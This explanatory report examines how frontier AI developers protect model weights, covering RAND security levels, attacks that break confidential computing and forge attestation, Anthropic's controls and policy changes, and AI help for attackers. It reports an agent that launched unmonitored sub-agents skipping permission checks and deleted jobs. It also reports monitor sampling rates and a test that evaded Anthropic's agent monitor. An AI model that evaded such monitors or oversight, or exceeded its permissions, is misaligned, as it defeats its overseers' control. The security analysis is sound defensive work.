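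A company could test SL3 fairly realistically, since an OC3 attack costs at most $1 million. But a few failed attacks would prove little, because a defence that fails one time in four would still stop ten independent attacks in a row about 6% of the time. No company can hire 1,000 people with secret methods for several years to test SL5, so confidence in SL5 has to come from checking its parts and reasoning about how they fit together.

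A company can also meet a checklist without stopping an attacker. It could have every measure in the SL3 list except control over an old backup, and lose its weights through that backup. RAND acknowledges that a fixed list may draw attention away from a company's particular weaknesses, and says the levels should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. A company that falls well short of a list still has good reason to worry. Certification is another difficulty, because under the draft SL5 Standard the company's own security chief would certify its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether self-certification gives any real assurance compared with government approval.

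SL5 partly copies the US government's rules for protecting classified information, but matching those rules is not enough. US intelligence agencies follow them, and RAND lists these agencies among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. SL5 also includes measures suited to weights, such as tight limits on outgoing data. These limits would be much less useful for protecting the small files and documents that spies usually take.

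It may be impossible to protect model weights that are in constant use from a state that makes stealing them a top priority. In 2024, RAND said that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that ordinary products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The task force proposes disconnecting the system, which could work for a model that a company uses only for its own research. A company with millions of customers would also have to withhold its most dangerous models from sale or find a way to serve them from protected hardware.

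Imperfect protection would still be useful. RAND estimates that even a leading cyber power can run only a handful of OC5 operations a year. Such a state would have to use one of them to attack a company that had reached SL4, leaving fewer for other targets.

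## Can hardware protect weights while a model is running?

A company can encrypt its weights in storage and when sending them over a network, so that a thief who copies the file also needs the key. But chips can't calculate with encrypted weights at a practical speed, so the company has to decrypt them to run the model. In a commercial service, the decrypted weights stay in the accelerators' memory for as long as the service runs, often in another company's data centre. Jain, Go and Mahajan (*CloakLM*, 2026) consider weights more exposed here than during training, because a finished model's weights stay the same and the company puts copies in many places.

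The main defence is confidential computing, which RAND recommends from SL4 upwards. It hides the data from the machine's operator by processing it in a protected area of the chips, called a trusted execution environment.

### From encrypted file to running model

The developer sends the encrypted file to a server, whose main processor starts a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer with encrypted memory. The processor encrypts that memory with a key that the server's own operating system never receives. At this stage, the developer has to trust its own encryption and the maker of the processor, usually Intel or AMD.

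The accelerator, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia, then starts in a protected mode, using firmware that Nvidia has signed. It agrees on secret keys with the virtual machine to encrypt what they send each other. Nvidia publishes few details of this process and keeps most of the code secret, so developers have to trust a design they can't fully inspect. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to work out much of it from patents and intercepted messages between components.

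The next step is attestation, a signed proof that a chip is genuine and runs the expected software. The processor signs a fingerprint of the software in the virtual machine. The GPU signs its own report with a key derived from a secret that Nvidia burned into the chip during manufacturing. The developer can check both signatures using certificates from the chip makers, but the check is reliable only if nobody has extracted a signing key from such a chip.

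A key server, which the developer can run on its own premises, compares the reports with a list of approved hardware and software. If they match, it sends the decryption key to the virtual machine. The developer must trust everyone who can change that list, since a dishonest employee could approve a program that copies the weights. *AI Security Priorities* adds that the hardware vendor manages keys by default in current systems, which gives a thief another company to attack.

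Finally, the virtual machine decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them before sending them to the GPU, which decrypts them inside a protected part of its memory. An intruder who takes over the virtual machine through a flaw in its software can bypass all these protections, so the developer still needs egress limits.

Published accounts disagree about whether the GPU's memory is encrypted. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 does not encrypt it but the newer B100 does. Jain and colleagues write that even the newer generation only controls which programs may read the memory, so someone who probed the hardware could still recover the weights. A developer worried about attacks by states should plan as if the memory is unencrypted until Nvidia publishes enough for outsiders to check.

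Large models also need several GPUs, and the H100 does not encrypt the direct links between them. Newer chips do, and Nvidia's largest group of protected GPUs now fills a rack. Jain and colleagues point out that the protection does not cover traffic between racks, and that one unprotected machine in a group is enough to break it.

### How much protection slows a model

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the performance of the same workloads with confidential computing on and off, using a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs.

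| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on one GPU, adapted software | under 1% |
| Answering requests on four GPUs, well configured | about 1.5% |
| Answering requests on eight GPUs, well configured | about 3% |
| Answering requests on one GPU, software as shipped | 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The software makes such a difference because every instruction to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, the processor sent 181 separate instructions for each step of writing an answer, and the step took 2.4 times as long with protection on. When the software bundled the instructions into one, the step took only 4% longer than without protection. Training is slower because the GPUs must encrypt the large updates they exchange.

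A company that loses 3% of its speed needs about 3% more chips for the same output. If it loses 35%, it needs

1 ÷ (1 − 0.35) ≈ 1.54 times as many.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they measured speed but did not test security. They used a single server whose eight GPUs have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total, too little for the two-terabyte model from earlier sections. They did not measure how much protecting traffic between servers slows a model down.

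Jain and colleagues cite older figures that put the slowdown at 10 to 20%, and say that companies still serve most models to customers without this protection. *AI Security Priorities* describes two efforts to bring it into production for customers' requests, one by Microsoft and OpenAI on Microsoft's Azure cloud and the other by Amazon and Anthropic on Amazon's cloud. It presents both as work under way and doesn't claim that either already protects a leading model's weights. Google DeepMind's safety framework also lists confidential computing among the planned protections for its highest-risk models. The companies have a commercial reason to continue, because they can use the same hardware to assure a bank or hospital that the AI company's staff can't read its data.

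### Attacks by someone who can open the server

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a server's memory and the motherboard.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 (older) | under €50 | Access to read and change protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 (older) | at most $1,000 | Secrets from protected memory, including Intel attestation keys |
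| TEE.fail | DDR5 (current) | under $1,000 | Attestation keys from Intel systems and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the interposers in the first two attacks, including WireTap, at $50 to $1,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts.

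All three attacks require physical access to the machine. Battering RAM needs only brief access to the motherboard and leaves no trace, according to KU Leuven, the university where some of its inventors work. For TEE.fail, the attacker must also control the server's operating system. A dishonest operator, whom confidential computing is supposed to keep out, would have little difficulty getting that control.

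The attacks succeed because of a compromise in how the processors encrypt memory. Intel's earlier design for personal computers changed the encrypted form of data with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel adopted a simpler method, in which the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values and sometimes deduce a secret without breaking the encryption. The server design also dropped checks that would have revealed tampering.

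Stealing attestation keys threatens model weights more than reading one machine's memory does. With a stolen key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a false report that an ordinary computer was protected. They also presented another computer's Nvidia report as their own, which let them pass the check while running programs without protection. A thief could in principle extract an attestation key from a server they had bought, then use it to try to get a developer's key server to send the weights' decryption key to an unprotected machine.

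The thief would still need the encrypted weights, and a key server that accepts only listed machines in known buildings would refuse the request. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists or checking machines' locations. Their demonstrations are evidence of a flaw in attestation, but they targeted blockchain services and small AI applications, so they do not show how well a leading developer's own key server would withstand a similar attack.

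Some later attacks don't require anyone to open the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. Whoever has that secret can undermine attestation for the chip. In *TDXRay* (2026), Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues studied what an operator can infer about a protected program on Intel processors from side effects such as its pattern of memory use. They note that the threat models of most systems exclude this kind of leak, leaving application developers to deal with it.

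### Why chip makers exclude physical attacks

According to SecurityWeek, Intel and AMD responded to all three interposer attacks in much the same way, saying that their products do not claim to stop someone with physical access. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no fix for TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) does not change the company's earlier position. In response to the first two attacks, Intel had recommended a setting on newer processors that adds protection against Battering RAM, and had advised customers to find out who physically controls the machines they rely on.

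The makers designed these products for data centres, where they expected the operator to guard the building, so they focused on an intruder or administrator who controls the server's software. Stronger memory encryption would also reduce speed, and Intel has said that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust fix in hardware is unrealistic for now. For GPUs, Gu and colleagues say that probing the memory inside the package is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That is a better reason to exclude an attack from the threat model than Intel and AMD have for excluding attacks that use interposers costing at most about $1,000.

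Leaving out physical attacks is reasonable for a company that mainly fears criminals, because RAND considers criminals unlikely to get far through unauthorised physical access. Confidential computing forces criminals who have broken into the server's software to find another way to the weights, which could prevent the theft.

RAND, however, considers states' top-priority operations very likely to succeed by the same route. KU Leuven says an attacker might reach the motherboard through maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance. A government could also order a cloud provider on its territory to open the server, or tamper with equipment before it arrives. The price of the interposer makes no difference to such an attacker. The developer has to combine protected chips with guards, screened technicians and control over deliveries, as the draft SL5 Standard does, and should avoid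 placing its best models in a country whose government might want them.

### CloakLM

Jain and colleagues propose a defence against attackers who copy weights directly from GPU memory. Serving software normally loads a model's layers in order and stores each in one continuous stretch of memory, so an attacker can work out where each layer begins and ends. The researchers' program, CloakLM, loads the layers in random order and scatters them across memory in 2-megabyte pieces. It can also move the pieces while the model runs. The serving software keeps track of where the pieces are and works as usual. CloakLM also fills spare capacity on the connection to the GPU with meaningless traffic, to slow down anyone copying the memory over it.

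The researchers tested CloakLM on open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Without it, they reassembled 11 gigabytes of a Llama model from copied memory in about eight hours, but with it they could not reassemble even 64 megabytes in that time. Because of the extra traffic, copying 48 gigabytes took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds. CloakLM did not slow the models' answers, although the smallest model took about nine seconds longer to load.

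A second test concerned attackers who record data on its way to the GPU. CloakLM reduced the accuracy of the stolen model from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing between its two possible answers. But the model was a small classifier rather than a language model, and the researchers simulated the recording because they lacked the hardware for a real one.

CloakLM assumes that nobody has compromised the server's operating system or drivers. An intruder who controls them can find out where the pieces are. Confidential computing is designed for that case, so the two defences complement each other. The pieces also remain unencrypted, with about a million weights in each, so a thief could keep the scrambled copy and try again years later with better methods. Jain and colleagues want reassembly to cost more than training an equivalent model, but one failed eight-hour attempt is weak evidence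 that a state would fail, when its alternative is to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. CloakLM's overhead is low enough to make it worth adding, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to stop a patient attacker.

### Secure weight modules

*AI Security Priorities* proposes replacing current systems, in which any of dozens of components could expose the weights, with a secure weight module (SWM), a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computing with them. An SWM would have no operating system or drivers, and its circuits could only run the model. One part of its memory would hold the weights and another the questions and answers, with fixed connections that prevent weights from passing into the second part. A separate monitor would stop the device if it did anything unexpected, and the device would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it.

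Banks and governments already use sealed devices of this kind for cryptographic keys, but those contain fairly simple chips, and an SWM would need the power of a full GPU. Nobody has built one. The proposal's target is a slowdown of less than 10%. It cites leading firms' estimates that a casing able to resist state attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop, and projects several years for the complete module. A large model would need many modules, with secure connections between them. The developer would still have to trust the manufacturer, and to update the firmware without giving an attacker a way in.

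*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a more extreme approach by the chip company Taalas, which builds a model's weights permanently into a chip's circuits. An intruder on the network could not copy the weights from the chip as a file. But the developer would have to give the weights to the chip's manufacturer and order new chips for every new model.

A sealed device can't prevent distillation, but *AI Security Priorities* suggests that an SWM could make its answers less revealing. It could hide the model's intermediate reasoning, give less detail about token probabilities, or add a little noise to those probabilities. Cryptographers spent decades proving which operations a device can safely perform with a secret key, but nobody has done the equivalent work for language models.

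## How well do AI companies protect their weights today?

AI companies publish little about how they guard their weights, partly because a detailed description would help a thief. Anthropic's protections are the best documented, since it lists some of its controls and names attackers it does not expect to stop. Its weaknesses are therefore better known than its competitors', but not necessarily worse.

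### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic protects its most capable models to a standard it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which covers both misuse and theft. It first applied the standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions more than 100 new security controls, and its *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable ones.

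| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Egress limits | Slow down anyone copying weights out of sensitive systems |
| Two-party authorisation | Makes a second employee approve each request for access to weights |
| Software allowlist | Lets employees' devices run only approved programs |
| Physical login keys | Stop a fake login page from capturing a usable login |
| Device approval | Admits only devices that Anthropic manages to systems holding weights |
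| Cloud storage restrictions | Block attempts to save weights outside the protected area |
| Short sessions | Make users of powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour |
| Network segmentation | Hinders an intruder in a less sensitive system from reaching the others |
| Central monitoring | Collects activity records and searches them for unusual patterns |
| Network location checks | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved networks, even with a valid login |

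Some of these controls strengthen one another. Suppose an attacker steals a login that lasts an hour, and the company caps outgoing data at one megabyte per second, as in the earlier example. Before the session ends, the attacker can take at most

3,600 seconds × 1 megabyte per second = 3,600 megabytes,

or about 0.2% of a two-terabyte file. An attacker who controls an employee's computer could wait for the next login and continue. Anthropic's list doesn't give its actual cap. In 2025 the company called its egress limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time, until a thief would find it very difficult to finish before someone noticed. The February report claims only that the limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect.

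Under the two-party rule, an employee who wants access to weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval. The access then expires automatically. The rule depends on the colleague paying attention. According to the February report, Anthropic's employees have become careless about a similar kind of approval. They often have to approve commands before Claude Code can run them, and hardly any are malicious, which has made employees less careful. Even simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant can get past them. Requests for weights are presumably rarer and more obviously serious, so colleagues may read them more carefully. Neither document reports how often they refuse one.

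In 2025 Anthropic also said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, and one that leads to the weights is enough for a thief.

Several of the ten controls, including physical keys and two-party authorisation, appear in RAND's lists for SL2 and SL3. The ten do not include confidential computing or egress limits enforced in hardware, both of which RAND requires at SL4.

### The attackers Anthropic does not expect to stop

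Anthropic designed ASL-3 to protect weights against hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies, and state hackers who attack many organisations indiscriminately. It does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or the roughly ten non-state groups that have state-like resources and can develop new attacks using zero-days.

The standard also excludes "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines by access rather than skill. The term includes anyone who has continuing access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. The only insiders ASL-3 covers are therefore those who can't request access to those systems. RAND's SL3, which belongs to a different scale, should stop insiders as well as criminal gangs, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

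Some of the ten controls do hinder the excluded insiders. Two-party authorisation, for example, forces a dishonest engineer to deceive or recruit a colleague. Anthropic says it can't promise such measures will be enough. It wrote in February that defending against sophisticated insiders and capable states would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

Anthropic's second Risk Report, in August 2026, kept these exclusions. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar. Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' systems, and the claim makes its own position look less unusual. But the claim is consistent with RAND's judgement that a determined state can get into almost any system connected to the internet.

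The August report also gives three reasons why protecting the weights is getting harder. Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity from different providers, whose security varies. AI models improve faster than defences do, which helps attackers. And as Anthropic makes distillation and anonymous use more difficult, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

The report lists the same ten controls, but Anthropic removed its caveats about six of them from the public version without saying which six. If every combination of six is equally likely, the chance that neither egress limits nor two-party authorisation has a hidden caveat is

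(4 ÷ 10) × (3 ÷ 9) ≈ 13%.

Hiding the caveats makes sense because they would help a thief find weak points. But outsiders then know only that most of the listed controls have some limitation, not how serious those limitations are.

Anthropic also has more to lose now. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report discloses an unreleased model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that Anthropic intends to use only internally. He notes that security for Anthropic's weights is still at ASL-3. A state could not buy access to this model, so it would have more reason to steal it.

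### What went wrong at Anthropic in 2026

The August report describes several failures of control. None was a known theft of weights, but they give some idea of how reliable the company's safeguards are in practice.

In one case, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks. Anthropic wasn't monitoring any of them, and staff discovered the problem because one deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent made an honest mistake but has no record to confirm it. An intruder who hijacked such an agent to copy files without deleting anything would have been much harder to notice.

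Anthropic has since added controls that would very probably block the same shortcut. Its monitoring of AI agents still doesn't cover every employee or all use of the sensitive machines, and for some kinds of traffic it checks only 0.2% of requests. If an agent made 100 harmful requests and the monitor chose at random, the chance of its checking at least one would be

1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 18%.

This monitoring is mainly for detecting misbehaving models, and Anthropic has separate systems for detecting intruders and dishonest staff. But an intruder may use an AI agent, as the spies and criminals in earlier cases did.

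Another failure lasted eleven months, until April 2026. During that time, about 50,000 people at outside companies that rate Claude's answers could use the models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of dangerous use. This failure concerned misuse, but a control on weights could fail in the same way if someone disabled it for a good reason and that also disabled the alarm meant to reveal the change.

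The August report also explains how outsiders reached Mythos Preview in April. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key. The key worked for roughly two weeks before Anthropic learned about the access, which it then cut off within 90 minutes. Anthropic says nobody reached the weights. An attacker moving data at one megabyte per second could copy about 1.2 terabytes in two weeks.

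### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argues that weights are only as safe as the data centres that hold them. Customers can use Claude through Anthropic or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Staff at these three cloud companies maintain the machines and administer the software the model runs on. Google also competes with Anthropic in building frontier models.

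Whether ASL-3 covers theft by one of those employees depends on how the thief is classified. Anthropic includes corporate espionage teams among the attackers ASL-3 should stop, and a cloud company that organised a theft would seem to be one. But a technician with access to machines that process the weights also fits the definition of a sophisticated insider, whom Anthropic excludes. The definition doesn't require an insider to work for Anthropic. However, Anthropic's 2025 list of covered attackers referred to "internal employees", which suggests that the company was thinking mainly of its own staff.

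Anthropic's 2025 report covers attacks on cloud providers and requires partners that run its models to have equivalent security. For example, they must control and record access, separate the models from other systems, guard against insiders and test their defences. These requirements are a reasonable response if Anthropic can enforce them, but the report does not explain how the company checks that partners comply, or what it would do if a very large provider didn't.

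Habryka's point is strongest when one counts people. In the earlier example, 20 employees could copy the weights and the company was 98% sure of each, which gave a 33% chance that at least one was dishonest. Suppose that three cloud providers each have another 20 people who could get at the weights, and that the same figure applies to them. The chance rises to

1 − 0.98^80 ≈ 80%.

The numbers are invented, and a provider's controls might prevent any one technician from acting alone. Still, Anthropic can interview and screen its own staff, but it must rely on a provider's judgement about the provider's staff. Confidential computing would reduce that dependence, but the interposer attacks showed that it does not stop someone who can open the server.

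There is some evidence that data centres are a weak point. TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes a study published in April 2025 by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Gladstone and former special forces soldiers who specialise in cyberespionage visited a data centre run by a leading American technology company. Gladstone concluded that today's best AI data centres are vulnerable to both theft and sabotage, and that some of those under construction might be impossible to upgrade later. It also heard of an attack on a top company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property. Gladstone did not name the company, so outsiders can't check the story, and it did not say that the thief took weights. Anthropic's remark in August about providers' uneven security is better support for Habryka, because the company had no interest in exaggerating the problem.

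### How Anthropic's commitments changed

Anthropic sets out its promises in a Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has revised several times since 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a record of the changes. These had the most effect on security:

| Date and version | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2023, 1.0 | First version |
| October 2024, 2.0 | Replaced many specific ASL-3 requirements with general goals; clarified which attackers the standard covers |
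| May 2025, 2.2 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders, and any insider whom a state has compromised |
| February 2026, 3.0 | Separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry |
| July 2026, 3.4 | Guaranteed the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance would receive it |

Before May 2025, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic gave two reasons for excluding more insiders. It was worried that many people with basic scientific training would get help with weapons, and it thought they were more likely to trick the public model into helping than to steal the weights. It also thought the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the overall risk.

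This reasoning overlooks that one thief can give the weights to everyone else. An employee who published them would give thousands of people a model whose safeguards they could remove, and LLaMA spread this way after a single person posted it. The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first declared a model protected to that standard. The version it met was easier than the earlier one, though it might have met that one too.

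The 2026 rewrite went further. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Once a model reached a certain level of ability, the corresponding protections had to be in place. The new policy lists Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for all developers in another.

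RAND's SL4 appears only in the second column. Anthropic recommends roughly that level of security for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. For the first kind, Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For the second, it plans to run ambitious research projects on security, keep thorough records of its AI development, and search those records for signs of spying. This is a weaker promise than one to reach SL4, because a research project may fail.

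Anthropic still commits to delaying a model in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good protections, it will match those protections before going ahead. Neither commitment applies in the situation that seems most likely, where several companies have similarly capable models and some protect them poorly. Under the policy, Anthropic might still pause in that case, but it does not have to.

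Models may reach the automated-research threshold soon. Mowshowitz describes a test in the August report in which models diagnose difficult problems from Anthropic's past work. The unreleased model scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate that a model could fully replace its research staff. Such a model would be extremely valuable to a rival government, and Anthropic has no binding plan to have SL4 ready by the time one exists.

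None of the policy's thresholds concerns hacking, so a large improvement in a model's ability to break into networks would not by itself trigger stronger protection for its weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* does say that hacking ability influenced many other parts of the report. Anthropic also held Mythos back from general release because of its hacking ability, but restricting who may use a model does not protect its weights.

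### Why Anthropic says it cannot do this alone

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite when it published version 3.0 in February. It had put ASL-3 in place on its own at reasonable cost, but it thought that the protections for more dangerous models might be impossible without collective action. It cited RAND's statement that SL5 is not currently possible and will probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models became dangerous. Instead, tests gave ambiguous results, which made it hard to persuade anyone of the danger, and governments focused on competition and growth.

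Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided it was better to be open about the difficulty. That is fair, and readers can now see the gap between the two columns. But the RAND remark it cites supports less than Anthropic needs, because the remark is about SL5 and the policy recommends SL4, which RAND did not call impossible. Many SL4 measures, such as banning personal devices near the machines or paying experts to try to steal the weights, don't depend on what any other company does.

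The policy argues that if one careful company pauses to improve its protections while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. This applies to weight security too, because a state that finds Anthropic's model too hard to steal can take a similar one from a less protected rival. It applies less well when one company is ahead, because its rivals have no equivalent model to steal. The leading company's security then determines whether a state gets the capability at all.

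Some help can only come from governments, such as intelligence checks on job applicants and warnings about a foreign service's newest methods.

### The December 2026 report on OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Reuters' account, carried by Daily Sabah, the *Financial Times* relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

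*OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (Gupta) quotes one expert on the record, Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined how the two companies protect themselves. She said they were "not even fully" at SL3, which she considers well below what it takes to stop a state like China. She thinks that to improve, they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access, all of which could slow their research.

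Anthropic replied that RAND had no access to its internal systems. It also said that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that companies and governments would have to keep working together. Access matters because a rating based on documents and interviews is less reliable than one based on an inspection. But other people can apply the scale RAND wrote, and Gupta does not name the assessors, so readers can't tell what they saw.

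Anthropic's rating of "at or just below SL3" is credible even without the unnamed sources. It is roughly what the company's own documents would suggest, since SL3 covers insiders who can reach the weights and ASL-3 does not. The evidence about OpenAI is weaker and consists mainly of the two sources and Rosen's judgement.

OpenAI's framework does have thresholds for hacking, High and Critical, and the company has rated GPT-6 Astra and two later models Critical, the higher of the two. If the security rating is right, it is more serious for OpenAI in one respect, because SL3 is not meant to stop states, which have the strongest reasons to steal a model that can attack hardened systems.

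The assessments cover only these two companies, so they don't show how well Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the leading Chinese developers protect their weights. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. This growth shows that companies accept the idea of such frameworks, but it is weak evidence of security, because the frameworks describe what developers intend to do as models improve, and a company may fall behind its own plan. A framework is useful for judging weight security only if it specifies which attackers it covers, which model capability triggers stronger protection, and what the company will do if that protection isn't ready.

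Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai publish the weights of many models, so theft matters mainly before release. They still have unreleased models and methods to protect. Weak security at these companies would also matter to other countries, because a criminal group might find a Chinese company's newest model easier to steal than an American one.

### What an outsider can check

Anthropic is certified under SOC 2, ISO 27001 and similar general schemes, but these certificates don't show which attackers it could stop. In May 2025 it reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range its own standard called for. Outsiders can compare this figure over time, but it measures effort rather than results.

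The company does pay outsiders to look for weaknesses. According to the 2025 report, auditors who examined the initial design of the company's ASL-3 controls suggested important improvements, and professional testers carry out simulated attacks. The report gives no detailed results, so readers can't tell whether any tester reached the weights, how long it took or whether anyone noticed.

A test of Anthropic's monitoring comes closer to public evidence. A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to get around the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic already knew about more severe weaknesses than any the tester found. The test did not examine whether someone could steal weights, which would require a different design.

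Version 3.4 provides for outside experts to review an almost complete Risk Report and publish their opinion. The review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic says its models have not crossed that threshold, so hiding the caveats on six controls did not require a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review but had not done so for the August report.

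Anthropic's policy asks for reviewers who are experts in testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. This expertise differs from knowing how to break into a cloud system, although Anthropic may divide the report among reviewers with different specialities. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting security is good enough.

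For now, employees are best placed to contradict the company. At least 200 of them receive the complete Risk Report, they can report violations anonymously, and the policy says Anthropic will not use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. This is a real check, but few of those 200 are likely to be security specialists, and revealing a specific weakness would help thieves as well as the public.

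Companies could publish more about their security without helping attackers much. They could hire a team to try to steal a model, then report how much time and money the team had, whether it started from outside the company or with an employee's login, how far it got and when the defenders noticed. They could leave out the flaws the team used. To confirm the result, an independent evaluator would need access to the company's internal systems. On the day the *Financial Times* published its report, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for evaluators to have such access.

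## Does AI help for attackers make today's security levels out of date?

RAND defines each security level by the attackers it should stop, such as criminal gangs at SL3 and most state operations at SL4. States differ from gangs partly in having more skilled people. RAND describes a gang's operation (OC3) as using ten and a state's (OC4) as using 100. If AI supplies skill and labour, a gang can do some things that used to require a state. A company that kept the same defences would then stop fewer gangs each year.

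In his essay on a sprint to SL5, Nevo expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources. He also expects attackers to adopt new tools faster than defenders, who must evaluate them, get approval and coordinate before using them on critical systems. In their policy memo *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino predict a similar lag unless governments give defenders sustained support. Neither work estimates how far AI moves an attacker up RAND's scale.

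The attacker classes themselves don't go out of date, because RAND defines them mainly by people, time and money. What changes is how much the money buys. A lone professional in OC2 has up to $10,000. Mythos Preview built complete exploits for known Windows flaws at about $2,000 each, so the same budget would pay for

$10,000 ÷ $2,000 = 5 exploits,

if the attacker had a model that good with its safeguards off.

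The lists of protective measures can go out of date, however, because RAND assigned measures to levels using its 20% threshold for an attacker's chance of success. Suppose AI raises a lone professional's chance of succeeding by some route from 10% to 30%. The measure against that route then belongs in SL2 instead of SL3, and a company that meets the old SL2 list no longer stops the attackers SL2 is meant to stop.

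RAND's estimates date from 2024. The 2026 study of algorithmic insights kept the same five classes, and the assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic reported in December 2026 still used RAND's five levels.

### Which routes AI makes easier

Nevo reprints RAND's 38 attack vectors. The table gives a rough sorting of them by what an attacker mostly needs.

| Category | Mostly skill and labour | Mostly something else | What else the attacker needs |
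|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 0 | |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 0 | |
| Undermining the access control system | 3 | 1 | Someone to plant a back door in a product or standard |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 0 | |
| AI-specific attacks | 4 | 1 | Control over a source of machine learning software |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 0 | 3 | Equipment near the machines or cables |
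| Unauthorised physical access | 0 | 7 | People on site, sometimes armed |
| Supply chain attacks | 0 | 3 | A hold over suppliers |
| Human intelligence | 0 | 5 | Money, recruits or threats |
| Total | 18 | 20 | |

Some attack vectors don't fit well into either category. Planting a flaw in a supplier's product may require an insider at the supplier, but a skilled hacker can also break in and do it. AI can help a spy write a convincing message, but a person still has to pay any bribe.

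RAND's scores suggest that AI does more to help amateurs reach the level of competent criminals than to help gangs match the abilities of states. The widest gap between gangs and top-priority state operations is in physical access, where AI helps little. Gangs already had a good chance in 2024 of succeeding by several routes that mostly take skill, such as compromising credentials, against a company with only basic protection. Extra skill could matter more against a company at SL3, which has fixed the weaknesses that are easy to exploit.

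### An imagined gang

Five criminals with $300,000 might spend six months trying to steal the weights of a developer at SL3. They would have about half the people and a third of the money of the largest OC3 operation. They could rent chips and run an open-weight model that hacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic claims that GLM-5.3 is such a model.

The gang can now look for unknown flaws in the programs the developer uses, which once took rare specialists. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000. At that price, the gang could pay for ten searches and have $100,000 left. It still might not get in, because finding flaws is easier than building remote exploits from them, as Mythos Preview's attempts on the Linux kernel showed.

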